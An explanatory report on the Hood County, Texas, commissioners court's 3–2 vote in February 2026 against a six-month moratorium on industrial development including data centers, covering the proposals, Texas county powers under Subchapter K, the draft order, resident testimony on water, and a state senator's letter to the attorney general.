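# The Hood County, Texas, vote against a data center moratorium in February 2026

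## Hood County, its data center proposals and the limits of county government in Texas

On 10 February 2026 the commissioners court of Hood County, Texas, which is the county's governing body, voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium on new industrial development, including data centers. A moratorium is a temporary stop on accepting, processing or approving applications to build. Demand for artificial intelligence has increased the number and size of data centers, which house computer servers. Residents testified for hours before the vote. Late in the meeting the county attorney disclosed a letter in which a state senator had told the Texas attorney general that counties have no power to adopt moratoriums. The legal question was whether a Texas county can pause development at all and, if most cannot, whether a 1999 statute written for Hood County makes it an exception.

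In February 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that communities in at least 14 states had already adopted pauses on data centers, and that legislators in New York, Georgia and other states had introduced bills to slow construction. More communities later adopted pauses, including Prince George's County, Maryland, which enacted a two-year pause in July, the longest in that state according to News From The States.

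### A rural county beside large power plants

Hood County is about 40 miles southwest of Fort Worth. In June 2026 The Texas Tribune put its population at 62,000, while the Dallas Observer cited Census Bureau estimates close to 70,000. The main town, Granbury, is on Lake Granbury, a reservoir on the Brazos River, and its economy depends partly on tourism. Smaller places include Tolar, with about 1,300 people, and Pecan Plantation, a residential community on the Brazos. Much of the county is unincorporated, or outside any city's limits, and many rural households rely on wells. The Paluxy River flows into Somervell County, to the south, and through Dinosaur Valley State Park.

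The area also generates a lot of electricity. The power company Vistra owns the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, just over the county line in Somervell County. The plant's two units have a capacity of about 2,400 megawatts, according to Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in a directory of data centers. Several gas-fired plants operate in Hood County itself, in an area called Mitchell Bend.

Mitchell Bend also has a bitcoin mine, run by MARA Holdings, whose computers, like a data center's, work day and night and need constant cooling. Neighbors have complained about the hum of its fans since 2023. County officials replied that state law did not let them adopt further noise rules, according to KERA News' *Hood County gives conditional approval to 2,100-acre data center development after pushback* (2026). Some residents then proposed turning Mitchell Bend into a city, which could have regulated the noise.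 Voters rejected the proposal by 86 to 52 on 4 November 2025, according to the Star-Telegram's *Data center battles erupt across Hood & Somervell counties*. By the time the first large data center plans reached the commissioners, many people in the county had already learned how little it could do about unwelcome industry.

### The proposals

The number of data center proposals in Hood County grew through the first half of 2026. At the time of the February vote the Tribune counted at least four, and residents had heard the night before that two more were coming. Later that month Commissioner Nannette Samuelson told a town hall that five of the county's six proposals were in Mitchell Bend, according to the Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents mobilize to rein in data centers*. In March Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan* put the reported number at seven. By June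 the Tribune counted eight, on more than 7,600 acres, or about 12 square miles. Developers had submitted seven of those to the county. The eighth, Project Patriot, was on land the city of Granbury had annexed.

Comanche Circle is the largest of the main proposals and set off the demand for a pause. Its developer, Sailfish, is a Florida-based real estate company that had not yet built a data center, according to Industrial Info's *Texas Lawmaker Pours Cold Water on County Moratorium for Data Center*. The site is ranchland near Tolar, about seven miles from Glen Rose. News reports in January and February gave its size as 2,600 acres, but Sailfish's *Concept Plan Comanche Circle* (2025), the document the commissioners had before them, gives 2,101.565 acres. Buildings, paving and other surfaces that rain cannot soak through would cover about 688 acres, a third of the site.

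Estimates of the project's power use vary even more. In February the Tribune reported nine data center campuses with a combined capacity of up to 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts). In June it cited the developer's figure of up to 3 gigawatts for Comanche Circle and two smaller Sailfish projects combined. Even the lower figure exceeds the capacity of Comanche Peak. The power could come partly from a new gas plant on the site and partly from the state grid.

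The minutes of the local water district record a request for 95 million gallons to fill the cooling systems over a seven-year buildout and 150,000 gallons a day after that. Sailfish's founder, Ryan Hughes, later told the Tribune that the number was wrong and that his three projects together would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day. Opponents have cited figures of up to 1 million gallons a day. The commissioners approved the concept plan with conditions in January 2026, then approved it without conditions in June. The next step was a more detailed site development plan.

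Pacifico Energy's Fort Spunky project would sit across the Brazos from Pecan Plantation. Texas Scorecard reported in March that it would cover more than 560 acres. The Tribune's June figure of 862 acres is probably better, because the paper reviewed the concept plans filed with the county. Pacifico has asked for 100 megawatts from the grid and up to 20,000 gallons of water a day. The project would also generate its own power, so it could use more electricity than it has requested from the grid. The commissioners approved the concept plan but revoked that approval in March, and Pacifico sued.

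Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, proposed Project Spectrum, 21 buildings at 2300 Coates Road that would draw electricity from Comanche Peak. Cleanview, a project tracker, lists it at 600 megawatts on 1,265 acres. The commissioners set conditions for the project on 29 January 2026 and approved its concept plan 3–0 on 26 May, with two members absent, according to the Star-Telegram's *‘We have to follow the law.’ Hood County OKs plans*. The project may never be built there, as Baxtel's directory records that Amazon said in September 2026 that it would not build in Hood County. Amazon plans a separate campus on Vistra's land in Somervell County, where site preparation was under way by 12 November, as Losek (2026) reported in *Amazon says site preparation is underway for Somervell County data-center campus*.

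The other proposals include Projects Red and Yellow, which would together cover 677 acres next to two existing power plants. Project Patriot, which has the longest history, came before the commissioners in July 2025 as "a proposed large capital investment" with 60 permanent jobs, and nobody at the meeting called it a data center. A Granbury economic development official said that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from answering questions about the company. The commissioners nevertheless voted 3–1 for a nonbinding letter of support. Granbury annexed the roughly 2,000-acre site in January 2026 and rezoned it for industry in April. Controversy followed, and by October a lawsuit had put a recall election on hold (Sentendrey and Freemon, 2026, *Granbury puts recall election on hold after lawsuit filed against city*).

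Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from secrecy and incomplete paperwork. Of the seven concept plans the Tribune examined, six contained no estimate of power use. Four named a possible source of power, and five estimated how much water the site would use. The commissioners were therefore voting on projects whose demands on the grid and the aquifer they often could not state. Commissioner Dave Eagle, who proposed the February pause, complained of "too many unanswered questions."

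The developers argued mainly that the data centers would bring in tax revenue. One company told the commissioners that it could add between $5 billion and $20 billion to the county's tax base. Permanent employment was a weaker argument, since one concept plan showed 2,000 workers at the peak of construction and 220 once the site was running.

### Why developers choose unincorporated land

Hood County is part of a statewide shift in data center development toward unincorporated areas. The Tribune's June 2026 analysis found 335 existing data centers in Texas and more than 248 planned. Only 12% of the existing centers are in unincorporated areas, but nearly half of the planned ones would be. Hood County ranked sixth among Texas counties by number of planned data centers and third by number per square mile.

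Experts told the Tribune that data centers are easier to build on unincorporated land because counties, unlike cities, typically cannot use zoning to keep them out. Robert Paterson, who studies land use at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the state has always treated counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers." Greg Harrell, chair of the Hood County Republican Party, told a town hall that people in the county "love a lack of regulation" and that the data center companies were taking advantage of it.

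Regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Older data centers mostly served cloud storage and were far smaller, and few cities have a suitable site for a 2,000-acre campus. Hood County also has cheap land, fiber lines and nearby power plants. The Tribune's percentages show where developers are going, but not how much of that is due to light regulation rather than land and electricity. Project Patriot also complicates the regulatory explanation, because its site ended up inside a city whose council could have refused the data center but was willing to rezone the land.

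### How a Texas county governs

A commissioners court has five elected members: four commissioners, each from one precinct, and the county judge, who presides and votes. Despite its name, it is mainly a governing body that sets the county's budget and taxes, looks after roads and adopts whatever local regulations state law permits. Three members must be present for it to act. In early 2026 the Hood County judge was Ron Massingill, and the commissioners were Kevin Andrews, Nannette Samuelson, Jack Wilson and Dave Eagle. The elected county attorney, Matthew Mills, advises the court but has no vote.

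A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, expressly or by implication, and a court can strike down an act beyond those powers as ultra vires. A city of more than 5,000 people, by contrast, can adopt its own charter and may then do most things that state law does not forbid. The legislature has also given cities, but not counties, general authority to zone, which means dividing land into districts and deciding which uses each district allows. Counties can regulate particular matters, such as the subdivision of land or building in flood plains, but most cannot refuse a factory or a data center because of its location.

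The legislature has made a few local exceptions, including one for Hood County. Subchapter K of Chapter 231 of the Texas Local Government Code, enacted in 1999, lets the commissioners regulate development in the unincorporated area, which includes the watershed draining into Lake Granbury and the Brazos. The Hood County Commissioners Court's *Approving Amendments to the Hood County Development Permit Regulations* (2026), the draft order for the pause, cites this authority in its opening lines. Subchapter K is also why Hood County reviews large projects at all. A developer first submits an outline called a concept plan, then a site development plan with the engineering, drainage, water and environmental detail, and can build only after receiving a permit.

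The two sides have the most room to argue over implied authority. Supporters of a pause can say that a county with an express power to regulate development must also be able to hold applications for a few months while it writes the regulations. Opponents can answer that the power to regulate building does not include the power to stop it, and that the legislature would have granted that power explicitly if it had meant to.

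A county that cannot forbid a project can still bargain with the developer. Massingill told his colleagues in July 2025 that a tax exemption might be the only leverage they would ever have over Project Patriot. Somervell County used that kind of leverage in an agreement with Amazon on 12 February 2026, two days after the Hood County vote. According to Baxtel, the agreement gives Amazon back 90% of county property taxes for 15 years, and in return Amazon accepts terms that include a limit of 65 decibels at the property line. Somervell County obtained this limit by contract, whereas Hood County officials had told the bitcoin mine's neighbors that they could not legislate further on noise. This approach works only if a company wants the tax break enough to accept the terms.

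In late February 2026, Hood County asked for a Texas attorney general opinion on its powers. Such an opinion is a written answer to a legal question, and only officials authorized by state law can request one. Texas courts give these opinions weight but can disagree with them. A favorable opinion would help the county defend a pause, but developers could still sue over it. An unfavorable opinion would not by itself cancel a pause, but it would give challengers an argument to use in court.

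### The conditional approval of Comanche Circle

The demand for a pause intensified on 13 January 2026, when the commissioners considered the Comanche Circle concept plan at a meeting of almost eight hours. For about two hours residents urged them to reject it, citing water, noise, traffic and the loss of a rural landscape. The plan did not show sewage and water lines, and although it relied mainly on private wells, the groundwater district had received no permit applications. The district's manager, Doug Shaw, expected permitting to take at least a year, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Officials Place Conditions on Data Center Plans*. Sailfish had not yet completed its purchase of the land. Hughes conceded that the plan "should indeed be improved" but called it a first step and said it met every county standard in force when he filed it.

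Massingill told the court that a state deadline, counted from the filing date, required a decision that day. The members could approve the plan, deny it or approve it with conditions. The county's outside lawyer, Blakely Fernandez, said it was unclear how an appeal would work if they denied it. Andrews favored conditional approval, saying that conditions would "put some teeth in this thing." The court approved the plan with conditions 4–1, with Eagle opposed. KERA News and the Star-Telegram's *Hood County gives conditional OK to data center but will consider moratorium* reported that Sailfish had 45 days to supply more detail on water use, drainage, wastewater and power generation, give assurances about the watershed, and explain how the project would avoid altering the area's rural character.

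The county's development commission, a citizen advisory group, had asked for stronger action. Its chair, county clerk Christine Leftwich, recommended that the county stop accepting and approving concept plans for industrial projects until it had comprehensive rules for them. At the time, the county had no regulations aimed at industry in its unincorporated area. Matt Long, another member, told the commissioners court that he would rather face a lawsuit than the destruction of the land. The court postponed a decision but voted unanimously to hold public hearings on 10 February on a one-year moratorium on large-scale development. By the day of the moratorium vote, the proposed length had fallen to six months.

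Even a one-year moratorium would not have applied to the project that prompted the proposal. Under Texas law, a project is generally subject to the rules in force when the developer applied, a protection known as vested rights. Fernandez told the court that a moratorium could not affect the Comanche Circle plan, which was already partway through review.

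## What the proposed six-month pause would have done

The pause began as a recommendation from the Development Commission, which has only an advisory role under the *Development Commission* section of the Texas Local Government Code. On 30 December 2025, the commission approved a motion by one member, Matt Long, that the county amend its development rules so that the commissioners court could temporarily stop any kind of development the rules did not define. Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the meeting, *Hood County development panel votes to seek power to pause industrial projects* (2025), puts the vote on 2 January, but the site published the summary on 31 December, so the 30 December date in the county's draft order is almost certainly right.

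The county's stated reason for the proposed pause was a gap in its development permit regulations, which it had adopted in 2000 under Subchapter K and amended in 2020 and 2023. According to the draft order dated 29 January (Hood County Commissioners Court, 2026), the regulations still did not define or address large industrial projects, and the county had not anticipated the demand for such projects.

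Vested rights gave the county another reason to stop taking applications while it wrote new rules. Developers who learn months in advance that stricter rules are coming have a reason to file first, under the old ones, and a pause prevents them from doing so.

Blakely Fernandez, the county's outside lawyer, told the Development Commission that under Subchapter K, the county first adopts a strategic plan and then adopts regulations to carry it out. She suggested that a narrow interim plan, with an addendum to the regulations, might be the least risky way to authorize a pause. The draft order amended the regulations immediately but left the strategic plan for later, so a challenger could have argued that the pause did not carry out any plan.

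### What the county would have refused

The draft applied the term "industrial development" to large commercial and industrial projects, such as factories, warehouses, chemical plants, mines, power plants, energy storage sites, data centers and other large technology facilities. The pause could therefore have covered a quarry, a battery storage site or the gas plants that developers wanted to build beside their data centers. Some coverage described a much narrower measure. CBS News' *Hood County moratorium on AI, crypto facilities fails in 3–2 vote*, for example, mentioned only AI and cryptocurrency facilities.

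The draft set no threshold for a "large" project in acreage, floor area or power use. A 2,000-acre data center campus would clearly have qualified, but county staff would have had to decide case by case whether a mid-sized warehouse or a small solar farm did.

During the pause, county employees could not have accepted concept plans, site development plans or permit applications for industrial projects. They also could not have taken fees, reviewed documents, scheduled hearings, drafted conditions or issued approvals for these projects. Staff would have returned any new application with its fee, and any work to process one would have been void.

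Returning applications probably mattered because, if the county had accepted and held them, developers could have argued that a 30-day deadline was running. Fernandez had explained in January that the commissioners have 30 days to act once a developer submits a concept plan, Texas Scorecard reported.

The draft would also have amended the findings in the county's regulations to assert a power to impose a moratorium on "any type of development" until the county could adapt its rules to new and unforeseen uses. That language would have stayed in the regulations after the six months ended, and later commissioners could have cited it to justify a pause on something other than industry. It would not have given the county a power that state law withheld.

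### The work planned for the six months

The order would have required the county to promptly hire environmental and planning consultants to work with the Development Commission on a new strategic plan, the county's land use districts and its development regulations. The commissioners had already approved a search for water and civil engineers on 29 January, according to Govly's *Commissioner's Court January 29, 2026 Special Called Meeting* (2026).

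The draft listed the subjects the new rules could cover:

- how much of a lot a developer may build on
- population density
- the size of buildings
- streets and roads
- water and wastewater facilities
- parks and recreational areas
- harm from inadequate water or wastewater facilities

Much of this list repeats the powers in the Texas Local Government Code's *Development Regulations Generally* (2019) section, but it omits drainage facilities, which the statute includes. It also omits noise and light, even though the draft's opening pages mention both and residents had asked the Development Commission for controls on them. A pause might therefore have led to stricter rules on water and building size but done little about the kind of noise that neighbors of the bitcoin mine had endured.

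A pause approved on 10 February could have lasted until 10 August at the latest, and the draft moratorium had no procedure for extending it. The county also had to publish the proposed rules for 30 days before a public hearing. To have new rules in force by the end of the pause, the consultants and the commission would have needed a finished draft of the rules by about 10 July, five months after the vote.

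Texas Scorecard reported that the county adopted regulations for data centers soon after rejecting the pause, so it could evidently write some rules in much less than six months. Without a pause, however, it could not stop developers from filing under the old rules in the meantime. In May the Development Commission recommended a longer pause of seven months, with a possible three-month extension, according to Govly (2026).

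### The findings and the state takings law

The draft listed ten possible findings, lettered a to j, each with a box for the commissioners to check if they accepted it after hearing the evidence. The findings closely follow the wording of a list of exemptions in the Texas Government Code's *Governmental Action Affecting Private Property Rights* (1995), a chapter that protects landowners against takings. A taking occurs when government seizes private property or restricts it so severely that the law treats the restriction as a seizure.

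| Legal need | Findings in the draft order | Related exemptions in the takings law |
|---|---|---|
| Watershed and recreation | The pause would help the county meet its duties under Subchapter K (a), prevent an immediate threat to the watershed (c), protect recreation around the lake and river (d) and allow a study of the floodplain (e) | Duties that state law imposes; grave and immediate threats to life or property; water safety, hunting and fishing rules; floodplain construction |
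| Groundwater and wastewater | The pause would give the county time to study industrial wastewater systems (f), prevent waste of groundwater (g) and prevent the land from sinking as wells draw water out (h) | On-site sewage; waste of groundwater; sinking land |
| Nuisance | The pause would let the county assess and reduce noise, odor, lighting and pollution that interfere with neighbors' land (b) | Uses of land that the county proves to be a nuisance |
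| Public health and safety | The pause responds to a real and substantial threat (i), advances health and safety and imposes no greater burden than necessary (j) | Measures that meet all of those conditions |

If one of these exemptions applied, the takings chapter would not have covered the pause. Otherwise, the county would have had to follow the chapter's procedures. Before adopting a rule that may result in a taking, a county must prepare a takings impact assessment, a written study of the rule's purpose, its burden on private property and the reasonable alternatives. It must then publish at least 30 days' notice, including a summary of the study. A rule adopted without a required assessment is void, and a landowner who wins a suit on that ground recovers attorney's fees.

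The draft called for an assessment of the permanent rules that would follow the pause, if those rules could amount to a taking, but not for one of the pause itself. The notice period was also too short, because the commissioners set the hearing on 13 January and held it 28 days later. The county was evidently relying on the exemptions, or on the view that a six-month delay could not be a taking.

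Checking the boxes would not have been enough to secure the exemptions. The nuisance exemption requires proof that a use is a nuisance, but the draft finding offered only a chance to study the matter. The groundwater exemption covers a county acting under its own statutory authority, but the finding described cooperation with a separate groundwater district. Finding (a) relied on the county's "obligations" under Subchapter K, but the section listing its regulatory powers reads that the commissioners "may regulate," which permits regulation without requiring it. The health and safety findings came closest to the statute's wording, but the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Private Real Property Rights Preservation Act Guidelines* state that a government's declaration of a health and safety purpose does not prevent its action from being a taking.

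The county had a better argument that the pause was not a taking at all. According to the guidelines, the U.S. Supreme Court has held that temporary moratoriums are not automatically takings but can be, depending on the circumstances. Texas law is broader and counts even a temporary restriction as a taking if it lowers the land's market value by at least 25%. A rancher who could still graze cattle or sell the land for homes would have had trouble proving such a loss from a six-month delay, although a lost sale to a data center developer might have helped the rancher's case. An assessment of the pause would have taken the county some time but removed an easy ground for a lawsuit.

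### An application filed on 9 February and another on 11 February

The draft order would have exempted any complete application delivered on or before the date of its approval. If the commissioners had approved it on 10 February, a complete concept plan for a data center submitted on 9 February would have been exempt, but a plan for a similar data center submitted on 11 February would not.

The county would have processed the first plan under its existing regulations, with a decision due by about 11 March. The plan's developer could also have chosen to follow the new rules once the county adopted them, or asked the county to suspend the concept plan's two-year expiration date during the pause.

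Staff would have returned the second plan with its fee. The developer would then have had ten days to petition the Development Commission for a waiver, and the commission another ten to vote on a recommendation. If staff had sent the notice on 11 February and the developer had used all ten days, the commission's vote would have been due by 3 March. The commissioners court would have made the final decision at its next available meeting.

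These steps resemble the Texas Local Government Code's *Waiver Procedures Required* section, which applies to city moratoriums. That section requires the city's governing body to decide within ten days, whereas Hood County's ten-day limit applied only to its advisory commission.

A developer could have petitioned for a waiver for any reason, including that the harms the county feared were irrelevant to the site. But the commissioners could have granted it only on credible evidence that the project was not industrial development, or that the delay would take away a vested property right or all economically viable use of the land. A data center that used almost no water would not have qualified on that ground alone. A developer who received a waiver would have had 30 days to file a complete application or lose the waiver, and the commissioners could have attached conditions.

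Without a waiver, the second developer would have had to wait, until August at the latest, and would probably have faced stricter rules. The developer might have argued that the attempted filing on 11 February had already fixed the old rules in place. Under the Texas Local Government Code's *Uniformity of Requirements* section, the rules that count are those properly adopted and in effect on the filing date. If the moratorium was lawful, it was one of those rules; otherwise, the county had no basis for returning the plan. The exemption and waiver provisions therefore could not protect the order from a challenge to the county's power to adopt it.

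### Whether the pause would have stopped Comanche Circle

Several accounts of the vote implied that the pause would have stopped projects already under review. The Texas Tribune reported that it could have affected four projects in early planning, including Comanche Circle. FOX 4's *Hood County moves ahead with data center construction despite resident concerns* described the measure as a moratorium on building a data center and reported that its defeat allowed the project to proceed. But CBS News called the effect on Comanche Circle unclear.

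The draft order mostly contradicts the first two accounts. It would have let concept plans that the county had accepted before the moratorium proceed under the existing regulations. The county stamped Sailfish Investors' *Comanche Circle Concept Plan* (2025) as received on 3 December 2025, ten weeks before the vote. Pacifico Energy's plan was in a similar position because, according to Citizen Portal, the commissioners had conditionally approved it under the rules in force when the company submitted it. According to another Citizen Portal summary, the commissioners had acknowledged while considering Amazon's Project Spectrum that a later moratorium would not change the rules for projects already on file.

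Opponents could still have tried to bring Comanche Circle under the pause, for instance by arguing that its application was incomplete. The exemption for delivered applications covered only complete ones, and Sailfish had until 27 February to supply missing information, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects moratorium on new data centers, large developments despite pushback* (2026). This argument was weak because the separate exemption for accepted plans did not clearly require completeness, and the state's vested rights law protects an application from the time it is filed, even if staff have not yet checked whether it is complete.

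The pause might also have affected the next stage of review, the site development plan. The draft barred staff from accepting new site development plans for industrial projects and did not clearly exempt those that followed from an older concept plan. State law probably did exempt them. In a 2001 opinion, the Texas Attorney General explained that the rules in effect at a project's first permit application govern the whole project, even if it needs a series of permits.

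Even if the county had refused the site development plan, the delay would probably have been short. Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reported in *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting* that the commissioners approved the concept plan, without conditions, only on 9 June. On that timetable, a pause ending on 10 August would have delayed the next stage by about two months.

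The pause would have mattered most for developers who had not yet filed. The two more projects that residents learned about the night before the vote may have been in that position. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supported the measure, was therefore right that the measure's defeat left the county open to further industrial proposals. But the group also predicted in its press release, *Hood County Residents Left Vulnerable as Commissioners Reject Data Center Moratorium*, that the defeat would "trigger" the construction of several gas plants. The vote approved no plants, and each would still have needed the county's permission.

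The same press release called the proposal a one-year moratorium, but the draft order capped it at six months. The Dallas Observer's *Moratorium Against Hood County Data Center Fails After Legal Threats* made a smaller error, reporting that the pause would have lasted "at least six months."

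## The meeting of 10 February 2026 and the 3–2 vote

The commissioners court met at the county courthouse in Granbury on Tuesday, 10 February, and held a public hearing on the draft order. The Texas Tribune reported in June 2026 that residents lined the walls and that those who could not get in listened from outside the doors. Dozens of people spoke, nearly all in favor of a pause, according to the Dallas Observer. Some wanted it to last a year instead of six months. CBS News reported that the commissioners were also considering further conditions for Comanche Circle that day, which helps explain why so much of the testimony concerned that project.

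All five members of the court were Republicans, but their party gave them no clear direction. That month, the State Republican Executive Committee, which governs the Texas party, passed a resolution opposing new data centers that evaporate large amounts of water in cooling towers until there were enforceable safeguards for water and the electrical grid. Texas Scorecard reported that Greg Harrell, the Hood County party chair, had drafted the resolution. The state lawmakers who intervened on the day of the meeting were also Republicans, and they took both sides.

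### What the residents told the court

Many speakers began by discussing water. Dianna Wright, who lives about two miles from the Comanche Circle site, told the commissioners that her home and livestock relied entirely on wells for water, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County’s proposed moratorium on data centers squashed by Texas senator*. Judy Hatch said the county did not have enough water for so many data centers and asked for a comprehensive study. Mary Jo Bloomquist objected to turning the river into "an industrial waste site," Texas Scorecard reported.

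Residents also said that the site was in a recharge zone of the Upper Trinity Aquifer, where rain soaks into the ground and replenishes the water that wells draw on. This was relevant legally as well as environmentally because the legislature gave Hood County its unusual powers to protect a watershed. KERA News reported that several speakers cited Subchapter K.

Residents worried about noise could point to the bitcoin mine. Brian Crawford, whose land adjoins the Comanche Circle site, called the mine "particularly troublesome" in an interview with CBS News. Two weeks later, Commissioner Kevin Andrews countered that he had held a conversation while standing five feet from the roof of a data center in Irving. His visit shows that a data center can be fairly quiet, but it is weaker evidence of how loud a campus with its own gas plant would be, or of how sound carries at night in open country.

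The complaints about power and air were connected. A data center that draws on the state grid competes with other users for electricity. The Tribune reported that by May, large projects had asked the state's main grid operator for 439 gigawatts, five times the grid's record demand, and that data centers accounted for about 89% of the requested power. Energy experts doubted that developers would build all of the projects. A data center that generates its own electricity puts less strain on the grid, but its neighbors live beside a power plant. Rita Beving, a consultant for Public Citizen, said that people near the gas plants would bear the health effects of the emissions. Joanne Carcamo, a resident, told CBS News that she feared for her children's health.

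Some of the testimony was about the companies. John Smith told the court that neither Pacifico nor Sailfish had built a data center and that they could not answer many questions about their projects. Chris Paulson opposed giving such companies tax breaks. Public Citizen's statement that day cited two troubled Texas ventures. Fermi America faced a class action from investors, and RELLIS had filed for bankruptcy in November, causing losses for the city of Bryan, Texas A&M University and others. Neither was behind a Hood County project, but the examples supported the residents' view that the commissioners should examine a developer's finances before approving its plans.

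Residents overstated how much land Comanche Circle would pave. They warned of more than 1,000 acres, but the developer's concept plan showed about 688.

### The water estimates

Residents estimated that Comanche Circle could use up to 1 million gallons of water a day at full buildout, or about 1,120 acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. Beving used the same figure for one of the county's projects in an interview for KERA's *Hood County to consider another data center moratorium despite potential legal concerns*. Neither KERA nor the Tribune reported how opponents had calculated it.

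The developer's figures were much lower. The household equivalents below use the Tribune's comparison, in which 150,000 gallons a day equals the average use of 500 American households.

| Estimate | Gallons a day | Acre-feet a year | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents: Comanche Circle at full buildout | up to 1,000,000 | up to 1,120 | up to 3,300 |
| Developer's request for Comanche Circle, in the water district's minutes | 150,000 | 168 | 500 |
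| Ryan Hughes of Sailfish, June 2026: groundwater for three projects combined | less than 50,000 | less than 56 | less than 170 |

The request in the minutes also included 95 million gallons, or about 292 acre-feet, to fill the cooling systems, which would add about 37,000 gallons a day if spread evenly over the seven-year buildout. Even with that water included, the developer's request is less than a fifth of the residents' estimate, so the estimate looks high. But Hughes later disowned the figure in the minutes, and his replacement figure covers only groundwater and leaves out any water from other sources, so the commissioners did not have a reliable number from either side.

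One million gallons a day is about 16 gallons for each of the county's 62,000 people. The effect on a household like Wright's would depend less on the county's total than on how far nearby pumping lowered the water in her well, which only a study of the aquifer could estimate. Existing data centers offered little guidance because, as The Texas Tribune noted in its report on the vote, Texas has no uniform way of tracking the industry's water use.

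County Judge Ron Massingill told the audience that the projects still needed the groundwater district to approve their water. He was right, but a groundwater district cannot deal with noise, traffic or smoke from a gas plant, which residents also wanted the county to study.

### The industry's replies

The developers and their trade association made their case mostly outside the hearing. Sailfish declined to comment to CBS News on the day of the vote. Hughes had spoken for the company at a special meeting on 29 January, where he accused the county of "rewriting the steps in the middle of the game." He argued that a developer who followed the written procedure was entitled to approval. The company also said it had designed the site to minimize effects on the surrounding area (Lee, 2026, *North Texas county explores data center moratorium*).

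Hughes answered the water complaint more directly in June, when he told the Tribune that two nearby golf courses used more water per acre than his three data center projects combined. A per-acre comparison favors a developer with a very large site, because land without buildings or cooling equipment lowers the average. It also does not show how much water the project would pump in total.

Dan Diorio, vice president of state policy at the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, said the industry supported over 363,000 Texas jobs and generated $3.2 billion in state and local taxes in 2023, the Tribune reported. He said the companies were committed to being "responsible and responsive neighbors."

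Those are statewide totals and do not measure what Hood County would gain. A count of jobs "supported" also usually includes supplier and construction work, not just jobs inside the data centers. Beving argued that a project might employ as many as 1,000 people during construction and 100 or fewer afterward. The tax argument was stronger, since even a data center with a small staff is an expensive property. The county's tax revenue would depend on whether it granted the tax breaks that several developers had sought. Diorio's figures were also not an answer to the residents' main request. Most speakers had asked for time to study the projects, and the prospect of tax revenue is not in itself a reason to decide within six months.

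### The county attorney's advice and the lawmakers' letter

County Attorney Matthew Mills had argued against a moratorium for weeks, according to KERA, because he feared that the state would sue the county. "I don't believe you have the authority to do a moratorium period," he told the commissioners. Mills said he knew that this was not what the people wanted and that he was not trying to "cheerlead for data centers."

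Andrews and Massingill had also said repeatedly, before Mills disclosed the letter, that Texas counties had little authority to restrict development, and they warned of lawsuits that Hood County could not afford. Commissioner Dave Eagle replied that Subchapter K made Hood County different. The Dallas Observer reported that the commissioners went into executive session, which is closed to the public, several times before they voted. They probably discussed legal advice, but there is no public record of what anyone said.

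About eight hours into the meeting, Mills read out a letter dated that day from State Senator Paul Bettencourt of Houston, who chairs the Senate Committee on Local Government, and State Representative Jared Patterson of Frisco. They addressed it to Attorney General Ken Paxton under the subject line "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development." Bettencourt posted it on X while the commissioners were in session. Much of the coverage of the letter named only Bettencourt.

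The two lawmakers wrote that a moratorium is not among the powers the state gives counties. They encouraged Paxton to investigate any county that adopted one and to "explore any necessary legal actions." They also said Bettencourt's committee would watch the matter closely and, if necessary, consider legislation, possibly including "effective remedies" for private parties harmed when a county exceeds its powers. Such remedies might have made it easier for developers to recover money from a county.

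The Tribune and the Dallas Observer both described the letter as a threat of legal action. Bettencourt and Patterson did not say that they would sue, and they asked Paxton to act only against counties that went ahead with a moratorium. For commissioners about to vote, however, the letter amounted to much the same thing, because passing a moratorium could bring an investigation by the attorney general.

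Eagle angrily called the letter "just a threat letter to us" and compared it to the Texas Rangers, the state's elite police investigators, coming through both sides of the door "to force a decision out of us." He said the timing was no coincidence and wondered aloud who was behind the letter. He had called Bettencourt several times without getting a call back. Massingill, who opposed the pause, also disliked the letter. He said its use of "ultra vires" was "putting everybody on notice" and added, "I don't like the way he said this."

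Bettencourt later gave KERA a different account. He said his office had begun drafting the letter with a House colleague weeks earlier, after hearing that several Texas counties were discussing moratoriums. The office had not communicated with the Hood County commissioners before the vote. He described his role as keeping people "out of trouble before they get into it."

Both accounts could be largely true. The court had voted on 13 January to hold the hearing, so a senator's office could have known about it for weeks. Eagle's unanswered calls fit Bettencourt's statement that there had been no contact. But weeks of drafting do not explain why the letter came out during the meeting. Bettencourt's post on X mentioned that the commissioners were taking up the item, so he evidently released the letter with the vote in mind. Nobody has produced evidence for Eagle's suspicion that someone else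 had arranged the letter.

### The vote

After Mills read the letter, Commissioner Nannette Samuelson urged her colleagues to stand on principle, "even if you stand alone." Eagle said he was disappointed. The court then rejected the moratorium 3–2.

| Member | Office | Vote on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Dave Eagle | Commissioner | For |
| Nannette Samuelson | Commissioner | For |
| Kevin Andrews | Commissioner | Against |
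| Jack Wilson | Commissioner | Against |
| Ron Massingill | County judge | Against |

Two other Republican lawmakers took the residents' side within hours. David Cook of Mansfield, who was running for the state senate seat that includes Hood County, said in a press release that the vote had disappointed him. About two hours later, Shelby Slawson of Stephenville, who represents the county in the Texas House, published her own letter to Paxton, according to Texas Scorecard. She wrote that Bettencourt and Patterson had overlooked the 1999 law. The commissioners had heard from only one side of a dispute within the legislature when they voted.

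### Whether the letter decided the vote

Several accounts suggest that the senator's letter influenced the vote. The Star-Telegram reported in its headline that a Texas senator had squashed the moratorium, and the Tribune wrote in June that "momentum vanished instantly" when the commissioners learned of the letter. In its press release on the second vote, *Facing the Threat of Being Sued by the State*, Public Citizen blamed fear of a legal battle with the state. FOX 4 attributed the result to Mills's warning about state law and lawsuits and did not mention the letter.

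The timing is the best evidence that the letter mattered. The commissioners had listened to hours of testimony for the pause, and the last important thing they heard before voting was a senator's request for an investigation. But the timing doesn't show that the letter changed any votes. The pause needed three votes, and no report identifies a member who supported it before Mills read the letter and opposed it afterward.

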